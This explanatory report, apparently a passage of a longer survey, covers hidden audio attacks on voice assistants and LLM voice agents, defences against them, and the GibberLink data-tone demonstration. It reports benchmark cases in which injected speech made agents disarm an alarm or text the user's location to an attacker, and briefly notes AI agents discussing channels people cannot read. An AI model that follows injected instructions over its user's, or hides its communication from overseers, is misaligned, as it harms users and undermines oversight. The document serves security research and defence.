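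The iPhone 6 Plus has hardware that can resist these attacks, but it amplifies sound less than later models, so it is also worse at picking up its owner's voice. Xia and colleagues played increasingly loud tones to the phone and found that its microphone circuit stayed linear up to 115 decibels, whereas the iPhone X's began to distort at 73. When they played a softly spoken request from 50 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke only 10% of the time and never carried out the command, while the iPhone X and XR succeeded every time. The researchers suggest that Apple may have increased amplification in later models to make Siri easier to use, which would also have made those phones more vulnerable.

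The clearest documented change by a company is Google's March 2019 lock-screen update, which limited what an attacker could do with a locked phone but did not stop the microphone from picking up inaudible commands. Pixel phones running Android 10 still responded to SurfingAttack in 2020, and most of the devices in the 2023 NUIT tests responded to that attack. The NUIT tests mainly used products from 2017 to 2021, so they don't rule out later improvements to microphones or to the software that checks for injected speech.

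## Hidden audio instructions to AI agents in 2026 tests

The assistants in the DolphinAttack and NUIT studies waited for a wake word, took one short command and could do only a limited set of things. A voice agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, accepts almost any request, keeps track of the conversation and can carry out several steps by itself. Attacks on these agents are a form of audio prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the audio an AI system receives so that it follows them instead of its user's.

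### What changes when an agent keeps listening

Several voice models released in 2026 listen throughout a conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's default voice models listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user to finish a turn. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as processing continuous streams of audio. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI offers to developers, can also act in real time, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

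Continuous listening makes attacks easier in one respect. Someone attacking Siri in 2017 had to wake it first, and its voice check rejected many attempts. With an agent, the user has already opened the session, so the attacker's sound only has to reach the microphone while the session is open. The microphone also picks up the user, the television and anyone else in the room, and the agent has to identify which words are meant for it.

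Memory and tools increase the possible harm. An agent that stores a false instruction may act on it in a later conversation, and one with access to a calendar and an email account can send out the calendar's contents by email.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where an agent's provisional interpretation of speech becomes a stored memory, a plan or a request it can execute. Before that point, the agent can drop a misheard phrase without having to undo anything, but some later actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone. A defence against injected speech therefore needs to work before the boundary. Xu and colleagues also point out that choosing a tool, running it and achieving the intended result are separate events. Most attack tests record only the first or second.

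### Transcribing speech or processing it directly

Some voice agents use a chain of separate programs, in which speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model decides what to do, and a third program converts the reply to speech. Others use a single model that converts sound into numerical representations and processes them alongside any text. A single model is usually faster and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice. But Xu and colleagues note that errors are easier to locate in a chain, because people can inspect what passes between the stages.

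A hidden spoken command can work on either design. In a chain, the command has to appear in the transcript before the agent can obey it, so a filter may catch it. A direct model may act without producing a transcript.

Models that process audio directly can also respond to sounds that contain no spoken command. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of speech, music and other sounds so that the changes resembled natural room echo. The changes led the model to produce an instruction the attacker had chosen and then treat it as the user's own. The victim might be someone who uploads a meeting recording and asks for a summary.

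Across 13 openly available models, the hidden instructions succeeded on average 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of misbehaviour. The evidence that the changes to the recordings are hard to notice comes from numerical comparisons, not from tests with listeners.

The team also sent altered recordings to three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral through their programming interfaces. Attempts to make the models misuse tools succeeded 58%, 65% and 41% of the time. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on a related open model. The attacker needs access to such a model to make the recordings. No sound travelled through the air in these tests, so they don't show whether the alterations would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room and picked up by a microphone.

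Mistral's Voxtral Mini, one of the open models, often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email. This helped limit the success rate to 59% in a two-step attack that read the calendar and emailed its contents. Written warnings in the model's instructions made little difference to most attacks, and asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28% of them. A detector that measured how much weight the model gave to the recording compared with the user's request caught 93%, but its detection rate fell to 69% when the attacker adapted to it. The detector also requires access to the model's internal calculations.

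### The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark

An attacker without access to the model can still play sound near the user. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark called AudioAgentSecurity to measure this threat. The team wrote and checked 200 pairs of requests, each with one harmless request and one malicious one, covering eight scenarios such as smart homes, banking and navigation. They used software to turn both requests into speech, then overlaid the malicious speech on the harmless speech to simulate an attack while the user was talking.

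The team disguised the malicious speech in ten ways, producing 2,160 audio samples. Two methods were meant to make the speech inaudible, one modelled on DolphinAttack and one using high frequencies. Five distorted the speech so that people would hear something but struggle to understand it. The other three used speech that the user might hear but not follow, such as speech in a foreign language.

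Eleven models processed the samples in a sandbox, a closed test environment with more than 50 simulated tools. A separate AI model then compared each response with the response to the harmless request alone, to help the team judge whose instruction the agent had followed. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison model can misinterpret meaning.

The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent followed the attacker's instruction, averaged 49.37%. The DolphinAttack-style method succeeded most often, at 81.55%, while whispered speech succeeded only 5.77% of the time. Rates varied less between models, whose averages ranged from 26.95% to 69.10%. The overall average weights all methods equally, including those that nearly always failed, so it understates the risk from an attacker who picks the most effective one.

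In one recorded case, the user asked the agent to turn up the air conditioning and it switched off the burglar alarm instead. That might alert the user, because the air conditioning doesn't change, but the user has less reason to suspect anything when the agent also does what they asked. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 69.10% of trials and completed the user's request in 41.00%. These add up to 110.10%, so it must have done both in at least a tenth of trials. With the high-frequency method, the figures were 86.5% and 51%, so it did both in at least 37.5% of trials.

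### Why weak models can look safe

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest attack success rate of the eleven models, at 26.95%. It also had the lowest completion rate for harmless requests without an attack, at 42%. An agent that often fails to understand or carry out instructions will also fail to carry out some malicious ones. The table compares it with five of the other models.

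| Model | Requests completed with no attack | Attack success | User's requests completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.00% | 69.10% | 41.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.50% | 50.50% | 23.20% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.00% | 49.60% | 29.30% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.50% | 45.10% | 34.60% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.50% | 32.85% | 16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.00% | 26.95% | 10.10% |

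During attacks, Flash-Lite followed neither the user nor the attacker in at least 63% of trials. Dividing attack success by the share of requests completed with no attack gives a rough correction for ability:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 26.95 ÷ 42 ≈ 64%
- Gemini 3 Pro: 69.10 ÷ 93 ≈ 74%

The correction shrinks the gap between the two models from 42 percentage points to 10. It is crude, because a model may handle clear and distorted speech differently, but it suggests that much of Flash-Lite's apparent safety comes from its limited ability.

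Liu and colleagues call this a "capability paradox" and suggest that better hearing makes advanced models more sensitive to disguised speech. Across all eleven models, ability and attack success have a correlation of about 0.8. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed slightly more harmless requests than Gemini 3 Pro and followed the attacker far less often, with a corrected figure of 48%. A capable model therefore need not be as easy to hijack as Gemini 3 Pro was. The benchmark doesn't show whether Qwen3-Omni-Flash was better at ignoring the second voice or worse at making it out.

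The harmless requests used for comparison had no other voice in the background. Some of the drop in completed requests during attacks may therefore have occurred because any second voice makes the first harder to follow.

### Separating the voices and checking the speaker

Liu and colleagues also built a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It checks the audio before the agent receives it, and doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice:

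1. A source-separation model splits the recording into two tracks, the main speaker and whatever else is present. If the second track is almost silent, CADV lets the request through.
2. Another model converts each track into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, and CADV measures how similar the two lists are. It adjusts the required similarity to the loudness of the second track, because a faint voice gives a less reliable description.
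3. Speech recognition transcribes the second track. CADV discards laughter, interjections and very short fragments.

CADV blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful speech. For the comparison in step 2, it uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is close to 1 when the voices are alike and lower when they differ.

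The table gives the average attack success across the models, with and without the defence.

| Method | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack-style | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| Pulse | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| Noise texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Changed speed | 42.32% | 20.36% |
| Spectral scramble | 32.95% | 2.32% |
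| Spectral inversion | 7.59% | 0.68% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% |

Average success across all ten methods fell from 49.37% to about 14%. CADV nearly eliminated the high-frequency attack, but the DolphinAttack-style method still succeeded in about a third of trials. Liu and colleagues describe detection as especially good for both inaudible methods. That is hard to reconcile with the DolphinAttack-style result, and they don't explain the difference. Two defences that relied on written instructions to the agent worked less well than CADV on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the only model the team used for that comparison.

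To test how often CADV blocks ordinary requests, the team mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six kinds of recorded background noise and measured the false positive rate, the share that CADV wrongly flagged. The rate was 1.5% or less with noise from a station, street traffic, a bus or a park. It was 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a meeting room where several people were talking.

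The third step helps explain these errors. It is meant to find commands, but it tests only whether the second voice says something meaningful and long enough, so a colleague discussing train times could pass as easily as an attacker. If one request in 1,000 in such a room carried an attack, CADV would flag about 350 harmless requests for every malicious one.

Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious request instead of blocking it, but acknowledge that frequent questions would also be a nuisance. The agent could ask less often by checking only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as sending money or sharing a location. The defence is less reliable if an attacker replays the user's voice or clones it well, because the two tracks then appear to come from the same person. The team left tests of such attacks to future work.

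### Simulated, sandboxed and physical tests

The headline figures come from audio that the team mixed on a computer. Mixing lets researchers run thousands of identical trials, which makes it useful for comparing models and methods. It provides weaker evidence about inaudible attacks, because those depend on how a particular microphone distorts ultrasound, and the paper gives little detail on how the simulation reproduced that distortion. The 81.55% figure is therefore mainly evidence that models often obey the injected speech once they receive it. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could get that speech through a real microphone.

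The sandbox results also support the claim that the agent would choose a harmful tool and fill in the details. They don't show that a bank would accept the transfer or that a phone would skip its usual confirmation screen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the records of tool use don't prove that every real product would carry out the same action.

The team also played attacks through the air. At a distance of 50 cm, average success fell from 69% when the source faced the device directly to 28% when it was at a right angle. Inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than audible ones. Foreign-language speech worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances from 2 to 5 m, but these were single results from three unnamed models, so they show only that the attack is possible at that range.

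The most realistic trial used a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent. Twenty volunteers from the laboratory, aged 20 to 40, each asked it to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played attacks at unannounced times. The phone carried out the attacker's instruction in about 60% of the inaudible attacks. Volunteers seldom noticed these attacks, but they often noticed the distorted sounds. They might hear a voice in the dialect and foreign-language attacks but not understand the instruction.

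In a separate demonstration on the phone, the agent shared the user's live location through a map app and texted the link to the attacker. This is stronger evidence than the sandbox tests because a real product completed a harmful action. But the demonstration covered only one phone model and used laboratory ultrasonic equipment. The researchers also write that their defence protected the phone, but they give no figures.

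Liu and colleagues argue that their results are realistic lower limits on how well such attacks work. The phone trial doesn't support this for inaudible attacks, since the two methods averaged 76% in the simulation and about 60% on the phone. The systems were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no evidence that real conditions help the attacker.

In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to send inaudible requests to speech-driven models, including requests meant to get around the models' safety rules. When 32 listeners tried to tell recordings with a hidden request from those without one, they were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background noise, which is about the same as guessing. Two of the three recording devices the team examined filtered out the high frequencies that one type of detector needs but still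 captured the hidden request.

A similar loss can occur later, when an app sends audio to a model. The examples in the guide to ADK, Google's kit for building agents, use a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which is too low to keep ultrasound. At that rate, any check for traces of ultrasound would have to run on the user's device.

### Company responses and newer models

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, among others, but did not say that any company confirmed or fixed the problem. Ling and colleagues also notified the affected companies, and they withheld the code that generates the hidden signals.

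Microsoft responded to the work by Chen and colleagues in a statement quoted by Christian in *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. The company thanked the researchers and said they had tested the model through direct interactions. It added that models often run inside applications, where developers can add further protection using Microsoft's tools and guidance. This fairly describes the study's limits, but it leaves much of the protection to each developer. Mistral did not reply to a request for comment.

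Google's Proactive Audio, a preview feature, might help against hidden audio instructions, although Google doesn't present it as a security measure. When it is switched on, the model responds only to speech directed at the device, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. This should reduce accidental responses to background conversation, but an attacker could address the device just as its owner does.

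Tests of newer models have mostly covered easier problems than hidden instructions. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, including some in which the caller openly asks for something improper, and reports that its agents are good at refusing. Hidden instructions give an agent a less obvious reason to refuse because they appear to come from the legitimate user.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received the user's instructions as text and untrusted material as ordinary, audible speech. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% when the same untrusted material was given as text to 1.3% when it was spoken on GPT-Audio mini, and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. These models may treat speech as less authoritative than text, which would be useful when an agent handles recordings for a user who types. It would help much less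 in a spoken conversation, where the user's instructions are also audio.

No independent test of hidden audio instructions on GPT-Live or Gemini 3.1 Flash Live appears to have been published. The AudioAgentSecurity results come from earlier models, so they can't show whether the voice agents now in wide use are more or less vulnerable.

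## GibberLink and AI agents that switch from speech to tones

Operators can also deliberately have voice agents exchange data through sound. In February 2025, software engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink, a program that lets two AI agents switch from spoken English to audible data tones. They built it at a weekend hackathon in London run by ElevenLabs, which makes AI speech software. ElevenLabs announced that the judges chose GibberLink as the overall winner from more than 300 projects worldwide. A video of the demonstration had more than 16 million views within days, according to BroBible's *Video Of AI Chatbots Speaking To One Another Using A ‘Secret Language’*.

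### The hotel call

HotHardware's *Watch Two AIs Freakishly Talk In Their Own Language* describes the video, in which an agent on a laptop plays a hotel receptionist and an agent on a smartphone calls to ask about a wedding. The caller introduces itself as an AI agent acting for Starkov. In the dialogue quoted in Felton's (2025) *Watch Two AIs Realize They Are Not Talking To Humans*, the receptionist replies that it is an AI assistant too and offers to switch to GibberLink. The caller agrees, and the devices exchange quick beeps from then on.

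BroBible reports that the first messages in tones were "Is it better now?" and "Yes! Much faster!" Viewers could follow the exchange because both screens showed it in English. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* describes this text as highlights, including questions about dates and the number of guests, so the screens may not have shown every message.

The tones in the video apparently travelled only through the air between the laptop and the smartphone, although the video's caption, reposted under Pidkuiko's name in *Two AI Agents on a Phone Call Realize They’re Both AI* (2025), calls the conversation "a normal phone call". The software ended the ElevenLabs voice session before the tones began, and no published account describes a telephone line carrying them. ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink* states that the method also works over connections to the telephone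 network, but gives no test results.

An older telephone connection would probably block much of the signal. ggwave's standard audible tones lie between about 1.9 and 6.3 kHz, according to the project documentation. The library plays six tones at once, each from its own part of that range. A call sampled at 8 kHz keeps only sound below 4 kHz, so it would lose at least three of the six tones. A call sampled at 16 kHz can carry all six, although speech compression might still distort them. The developers did not say which ggwave setting they used.

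### What the developers programmed

*Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces Starkov's LinkedIn answers to common questions about the project. The developers chose ggwave, an existing public library by Georgi Gerganov, as the most convenient and stable option they could find during the hackathon. The agents did not invent the tones or come up with the idea of using them. Starkov pointed out that dial-up modems had used similar methods since the 1980s.

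The developers gave each agent a tool, a piece of code that its language model can choose to run. They instructed the agent to keep speaking with people, but to run the tool once the other side was an AI agent and had agreed to switch. Running the tool ended the voice session and started ggwave, while the language model continued the same conversation. Each model still wrote its replies as text, which ggwave turned into tones and the other device turned back into text.

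The developers did not tell either agent that the other was an AI, and Starkov said the conversation was not scripted. ElevenLabs engineers audited the code, but the audit was not independent because the company hosted the contest and supplied the speech software.

Infobip's *Gibberlink* (2026) goes further and says that the agents had no rule for switching and that the behaviour emerged from their reasoning. But the developers say they wrote the rule into the agents' instructions, and the models only had to judge when it applied.

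Recognising the other party as an AI was easy in the demonstration because the caller announced that it was one. ElevenLabs suggests that agents can also recognise each other from timing and phrasing, but the hotel call did not test this. The described conditions for switching do not require proof of identity, so a person who claimed to be an AI and agreed to switch might trigger the tones.

### Transmission speed

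At 150 words a minute and six characters per word, including the space, a speaker produces 150 × 6 ÷ 60 = 15 bytes of text per second. ggwave's documented range is 8 to 16 bytes per second, which heise online's *When AI talks to AI* also reports. Its speed therefore ranges from about half that of speech to 7% faster. The table applies these rates to three messages. The booking record, an example from ElevenLabs, takes 36 characters as data or about nine words when spoken.

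| Message | Spoken | ggwave at 8 bytes/s | ggwave at 16 bytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it better now?" | 1.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Booking record with guests and date | 3.6 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 900 characters of English | 60 seconds | 113 seconds | 56 seconds |

ggwave also plays a marker sound at the start and end of each message, which adds proportionally more time to short ones.

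Luke Harries of ElevenLabs described GibberLink as 80% more efficient than speech, and BroBible repeats a claim that it shortens communication by 80%. Cutting the time by 80% would require sending the same text five times as fast as speech, at 75 bytes per second. Even the faster ggwave setting in the Darmstadt tests, 268 bits or 33.5 bytes per second, would cut the time by only about 55%. Infobip gives a speed of 150 bytes per second, more than nine times the maximum in ggwave's documentation. TechRadar's *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language* said it was hard to tell whether the tones were any faster than speech.

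Agents could save much more time by sending less text. Two agents that had agreed on a booking format could send a date in two bytes and the number of guests in one, which would take less than half a second plus the markers. ElevenLabs says that GibberLink agents exchange structured data like this instead of words, but the first messages in the video were ordinary English sentences.

Tones might also shorten the pauses between turns. A voice agent has to judge whether the other speaker has finished or only paused, whereas ggwave marks the end of each message. The developers published no timings showing how much time this saved.

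### Savings in computing and errors

Starkov mainly argued that generating human-like speech for another machine wastes computing power, money and time. ggwave uses a short calculation in place of the models that turn text into speech and back. According to TechRadar, the developers say this calculation can run on an ordinary processor, without the more expensive graphics processors that speech models use.

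This saving is plausible even if the tones are no faster, but the language model still has to process each message and generate a reply. BroBible repeats a claim that GibberLink cuts computing costs by 90%. Replacing the speech models could save that much only if they accounted for at least 90% of the total cost. Infobip traces the 80% and 90% figures to the hackathon demonstration and notes that no independent study supports them.

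Sending data as tones may also reduce recognition errors. Speech recognition can confuse similar names or transcribe a booking reference incorrectly, and the agent may then act on the wrong details. ggwave either delivers the exact characters or drops the message, and an agent can notice a missing message more easily than a wrong date.

Harries's description of the method as "error-proof" is too strong, since the audible version of ggwave stopped working beyond 1 m in the Darmstadt office tests. A message can also be ambiguous even when it is transmitted exactly. The phrase "around 3pm", Infobip's example of ambiguous language that structured data avoids, is just as vague when ggwave sends it as text. The agents would have to agree on a precise time format, which they could also do in speech.

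### The difference between unintelligible and secret

Much of the public reaction was about people losing control of what AI agents say to each other. In a Forbes article quoted by BroBible, technology commentator Diane Hamilton argued that a "secret language" between machines raises questions about transparency, and asked who would be accountable for a mistake that no human could follow. heise online reported fears that people could be shut out of such conversations if agents took over phone calls on a large scale.

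Starkov and Pidkuiko's tones were unintelligible to people but not secret. According to the forum post, anyone can open ggwave's public web page, play the video and watch the decoded messages appear. The decoder requires no password or key. One of the founders rejected the label "secret language" in an interview with Euronews (2025).

The decoder only partly addresses the concern. To follow a live call, a listener has to recognise the beeps as ggwave and have the decoder ready. Otherwise, they can read the messages only afterwards from a recording, when the agent may already have paid a deposit or shared personal details. With speech, the listener could object as soon as they heard a wrong date. The recording also has to preserve the tones, and a file sampled at 8 kHz would lose many of them.

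If the agents encrypted their text before passing it to ggwave, the public decoder would recover only characters that are meaningless without the key. The same is true of any other way of sending text, so the risk comes from the encryption rather than the tones. The inaudible version of ggwave would hide the exchange from people nearby, but not from anyone with a suitable microphone and decoder.

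A later scare came in February 2026, when some agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, appeared to discuss wanting encrypted channels that people could not read (Fortune, 2026). An agent that sought such a channel without its operator's approval would be a more serious problem than one that followed an instruction to use a public software library. GibberLink is not evidence of that behaviour, because its developers told the agents to switch.

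Viral videos are also weak evidence about what agents do. Euronews examined a clip in which three chatbots discuss an employee's badge number, discover that they are all AI and switch to high-pitched noises. The clip had hundreds of thousands of views, and Euronews identified it as one of several imitating GibberLink.

### Use by late 2026

There appears to be no public report of a deployed product that switches from speech to data tones when two AI agents meet. The clearest statement comes from Infobip, which wrote in mid-2026 that GibberLink was still a proof of concept and that its creators were not commercialising it. Infobip sells messaging services and gets some technical details of GibberLink wrong, so its statement alone is not conclusive, but no announced product contradicts it.

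GibberLink was designed for phone calls between AI agents, which are becoming more common. Google announced on 17 November 2026 that its Gemini assistant could phone businesses for users, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*. Deutsche Telekom's Kartik Sheth told Dina (2026), in *'It's goosebumps'*, that AI agents are also replacing the company's phone menus and that the share of calls they handle without a person rises every month. A personal assistant calling a large company may therefore reach another AI.

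Companies are still investing in improving speech for these calls. Shilovsky (2026) reports in *Twilio adds voice AI tools to fix live call issues* that Twilio, which provides calling services to businesses, added better detection of when a speaker has finished, higher-quality audio and a backup for failed speech recognition in November 2026. It also added tools that analyse transcripts to check whether an agent completed its task and followed company policy. These improvements also help with human callers, whereas data tones work only if both sides have compatible software.

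If both agents can reach the internet, one could send the other a web address and they could move the conversation to a network connection, much as Webex does after sending its ultrasonic token. This would be better than continuing in tones. Sending a 40-character address with ggwave would take 2.5 to 5 seconds. Tones would remain useful where the telephone is the only connection, for example if a hotel's booking agent has a phone number but no way for outside software to connect to it over the internet.

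Developers already have standard ways to connect agents over a network. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange messages and coordinate tasks. Infobip says production systems use these protocols for communication between AI systems, and reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer software by May 2026.

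Network messages are easier to log than sound because they reach the software as text or structured data. An operator can store each one with its time and sender, without recording audio or running a decoder. GibberLink's operators could do nearly the same by saving each message before ggwave turns it into tones. They would have to set this up deliberately, because the switch ends the voice session and its transcript would probably stop then.

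Neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that an operator keeps the messages or lets anyone else read them. A person in the room would also hear nothing when two agents communicate over a network, whereas GibberLink's beeps at least reveal that they are communicating.

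## Ways to detect and block hidden sound signals

GibberLink's operators can save every message because they control both agents. Someone whose phone picks up a beacon or an injected command has no such record, so they have to find the signal in the sound or block it before software can use it. Microphone permissions and device bans reduce the number of possible receivers, but neither involves checking the sound for signals.

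### Where a filter has to sit

A low-pass filter can block a near-ultrasonic data tone at almost any point between the sending and receiving programs, because the tone's frequency stays the same throughout. The filter could be in the loudspeaker, the microphone circuit or the receiving phone's operating system, and it would still let speech through.

In his gyroscope study, Guri describes two ways to filter sound at the sender, using either trusted hardware on the loudspeaker or an audio driver in the operating system. The hardware filter is safer for a computer that may contain malware, because malware that controls the operating system might be able to switch off the driver.

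An injected command is harder to filter because distortion turns it into speech before it reaches the microphone's low-pass filter. The table shows what happens to the earlier example of two tones at 25 and 26 kHz.

| Position of the filter | Frequencies that reach it | Frequencies left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the microphone | 25 and 26 kHz | None |
| After the amplifier, as in ordinary phones | 1, 25, 26, 50, 51 and 52 kHz | 1 kHz |
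| In software, after recording | 1 kHz | 1 kHz |

A filter that blocks ultrasound before it reaches the microphone stops the hidden command. If the filter comes after the amplifier, it removes the ultrasound, the clearest evidence that nobody spoke, but leaves the command. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021), a study by some of the researchers behind DolphinAttack, explains that only the voice remains after this stage, so the attack is very difficult to detect directly.

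Software can destroy evidence in the same way. The original recording of a NUIT attack may contain the near-ultrasound that produced the command, but converting the recording to a 16 kHz sampling rate removes it, so any check for it has to run before the conversion.

Moving the microphone's own filter is difficult. Manufacturers usually build microphones as closed chips, and an external electronic filter would need its own sensor and power supply, according to *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025). A filter between the membrane and the amplifier might also act too late, because Roy and colleagues list the membrane among the parts that can distort ultrasound. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different circuit that would recognise an ultrasonic command before the filter, recover the speech from it and subtract that speech from the recording, but they reported no test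 of it.

Ning and colleagues' filter is a 3D-printed resin attachment that fits on the outside of the device, over the microphone, and contains small cavities that absorb ultrasound. A single cavity absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities. The team instead placed three cavities in a row, 0.1 mm apart, so that they interact and each absorbs a wider band. In a simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. Side openings let in ordinary speech.

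The team tested the attachment on five phones and four smart speakers, using their own versions of DolphinAttack, NUIT and the long-range attack by Roy and colleagues. The attachment stopped more than 93% of attempts from half a metre away and every attempt at the longest ranges reported in earlier studies, though some of those long-range attempts might have failed without it. The devices recognised all the legitimate commands, which came from 20 volunteers and a speech synthesiser.

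The paper also lists two newer phones, an iPhone 16 Pro with iOS 18 and a Pixel 8 Pro with Android 14, among the devices on which the three attacks work. But its results give the share of attacks that the attachment stopped, so they don't show how often an attack succeeds on an unprotected phone.

The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 mm, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that such designs are often bulky and unattractive. It may also interfere with features that use ultrasound to detect gestures or nearby objects. It absorbs sound at 16 kHz and above, so it would presumably block a Webex pairing token too.

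### SoniControl

SoniControl, an Android app that detects and jams ultrasonic signals, needs no extra hardware. It searches for data tones between about 18 and 22 kHz, the band that beacons use. Many everyday sounds, such as jangling keys, extend into this band, so the app can't identify a signal by measuring the band's energy alone. It has to detect a signal that differs from the background without knowing which company's format to expect.

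Zeppelzauer and colleagues describe the method:

1. The app removes audible frequencies and measures how the remaining energy is spread across narrow bands.
2. It adjusts the measurements to reduce noise that covers the whole range, which makes individual tones stand out.
3. It stores several seconds of measurements, for example ten, and takes the median for each band as the normal background.
4. It compares each new measurement with the background and raises an alarm if a large difference persists.

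The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

difference = sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

For each band i, qᵢ is its share of the energy in one distribution and pᵢ is its share in the other. Suppose four bands normally hold 25% each. If a tone raises one band to 85% and leaves the others with 5% each, the difference is 0.80. If a passing noise raises one band to 40% and leaves the others with 20% each, the difference is 0.05. SoniControl's threshold is 0.5. These values are only a rough guide to the app's scores, because this measure has no upper limit and the paper gives a scale from 0 to 1, presumably after some adjustment.

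When the app finds a signal, it asks the user whether to allow or block it. To block it, the app first tries to get exclusive use of the microphone so that other apps can't listen. This makes no noise and doesn't affect phone calls. If it can't, it plays noise at the frequencies the signal uses, or across the whole band for a system such as Google's Nearby. The app can also remember where the user blocked a signal and block it automatically on the next visit.

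In tests on recordings, the app detected signals from Nearby, Lisnr, SilverPush and Sonarax, another data-over-sound system. Zeppelzauer and colleagues call the detection robust, but their paper gives no detection or false positive rates. They found that blocking worked in most cases but failed when the sender was loud enough to drown out the phone's noise. This is likely to happen with a television or shop loudspeaker, which can usually play much louder than a phone.

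The app also can't tell whether the user wants a signal. Nearby and SilverPush both trigger it, although people may want one and object to the other. A Webex user might get an alert on entering a meeting room, and blocking the signal could prevent the laptop from pairing. Asking the user is sensible, but most people would have little idea which company was sending the tones or why.

SoniControl would also miss many injected commands, because the speech they leave in the recording is outside the band the app searches.

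### Traces of distortion in the recording

A device can look for signs of distortion in the speech itself. In a small test reported in the DolphinAttack paper, Zhang and colleagues made 12 versions of "Hey Siri" with synthetic voices and recorded each one normally and as an injected command. The two kinds of recording differed between 500 and 1,000 Hz. A simple classifier trained on ten of the 24 recordings labelled the other 14 correctly.

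Seven of those 14 were attacks. A detector that catches 65% of attacks would catch all seven about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore shows that the idea can work but gives little information about its accuracy.

Roy and colleagues built a more thorough detector called LipRead. It relies on the squared term in the microphone's output. If v is the original speech wave, then apart from a constant and the overall volume, the microphone records:

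- Ordinary speech: v
- Injected speech: v + ½v²

Squaring creates difference frequencies in speech too, so parts of a voice at 200 and 210 Hz produce a new tone at 10 Hz. A voice consists of a fundamental pitch and higher multiples of it, each spread over a band about 20 Hz wide. The squared term therefore leaves energy below about 20 Hz, whereas people produce almost no sound below 50 Hz when they speak.

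The team first tried measuring the energy below 50 Hz, but fans, air conditioning and wind also produce sound there and caused false alarms. Faint attacks left too little energy in that range to stand out. LipRead therefore combines that measurement with two others.

One test is whether the low-frequency energy rises and falls with the speaker's voice. The squared term does, because the voice produces it, but the hum of a fan does not.

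The other is whether the recorded wave is more lopsided than ordinary speech. A squared number is never negative, so the extra term always pushes the wave upwards. If v swings between +0.4 and −0.4, the injected version swings between +0.48 and −0.32, so its peaks are 1.5 times as large as its troughs.

When an attacker disguises one of these traces, the change tends to strengthen another or damage the command. Roy and colleagues tested thousands of altered signals and found that detection remained accurate, but they did not prove that every disguise would fail.

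The evaluation used five hours of human speech and seven hours of attacks. LipRead detected 98% of all attacks (its recall), and 97% of its alarms were real attacks (its precision). Precision depends on how common attacks are, and in this test they made up more than half of the recordings. If the test had contained 700 attacks and 500 ordinary commands, the same proportion, LipRead would have raised about 707 alarms, 686 of them correct and 21 false. Those 21 false alarms from 500 ordinary commands give a false positive rate of about 4%. In a home where one request in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would produce about 42 false alarms for every attack.

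Later studies found that the traces vary between microphones. Zhang, Ji and colleagues report that the lopsided wave was a useful sign on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or iPhone SE. Ning and colleagues recorded one attack command 30 times on different devices and measured three features based on LipRead's. Lopsidedness differed by 81% across devices, and their version of the detector classified the attack as genuine on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro.

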